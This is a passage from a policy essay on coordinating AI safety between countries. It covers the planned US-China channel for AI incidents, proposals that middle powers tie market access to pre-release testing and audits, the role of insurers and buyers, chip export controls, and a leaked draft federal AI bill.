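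According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no date for the channel to start work and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in the same article, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

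Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing them. A government can't warn another about an accident that a company has hidden from it. The channel could therefore give the US government a reason to require incident reports from American developers, which would help them check on one another.

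In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the dialogue had been established and that the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such an exchange would be the closest the talks have come to a shared safety standard. Neither government is known to have published any result from the November round or confirmed that the channel is working.

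Nothing announced so far would slow either country down. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to as much as relations between the two countries would allow. He still saw value in the talks because they could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, the talks may do more to build trust than to help with verification.

### How can outsiders be brought in?

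Other countries have some influence because AI companies want their customers. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the EU make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. These countries could also share testing laboratories and a system for reporting incidents. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to agree on a programme before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

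A company with many paying customers in those countries would find it expensive to refuse. The threat would matter much less to a developer that gives its weights away, since it has few sales to lose and people can download the model from elsewhere. The threat also works only if the countries all keep the requirement. If one large market drops it to attract investment, companies have less to lose by ignoring the others.

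Buyers and insurers can discourage the use of some models that limits on market access don't cover. A hospital or bank could refuse to use any model without a certificate from an approved tester, whoever built it. An insurer could charge a business more for running an untested model, or refuse to cover it. These conditions apply to the user instead of the developer, so they cover even an open-weight model from a company that hasn't signed the agreement. They don't affect criminals, who need neither a certificate nor insurance, and they don't affect how a developer uses a model it hasn't released.

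Insurers also need a standard they can trust. Nuclear insurers could draw on decades of plant inspections, but an AI insurer has only a short record of incidents and no good way to price a catastrophe. It might require tests for the failures it expects to pay for, such as a faulty agent's mistakes, and refuse to cover the rare disasters that race avoidance is mainly meant to prevent.

Export controls on chips are a harsher way to deal with outsiders, because they slow foreign developers without needing their agreement. In the earlier calculation, if controls cut the outsiders to three-quarters speed while the members went at half speed, a four-month lead would last 16 months instead of eight. Transformer notes that careless releases by Chinese companies strengthen the case for such controls. But the controls also make it harder to persuade China to slow down too.

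Law is the most reliable way to bind domestic companies. If Congress made an agreed standard a legal requirement, Meta or xAI could no longer gain by staying out of a voluntary scheme, and evaluators would have a right to enter without a company's invitation. The law could also require companies to report to a regulator, so that none would have to trust an evaluator chosen by a rival.

But a law can also set a weak standard for everyone. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that later leaked. The bill was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, and thezvi judged it stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it clearly better than no bill. Critics also objected that the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Under such a law, a company that has promised more than the law requires would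 have competitors who can do less and still truthfully claim to comply.
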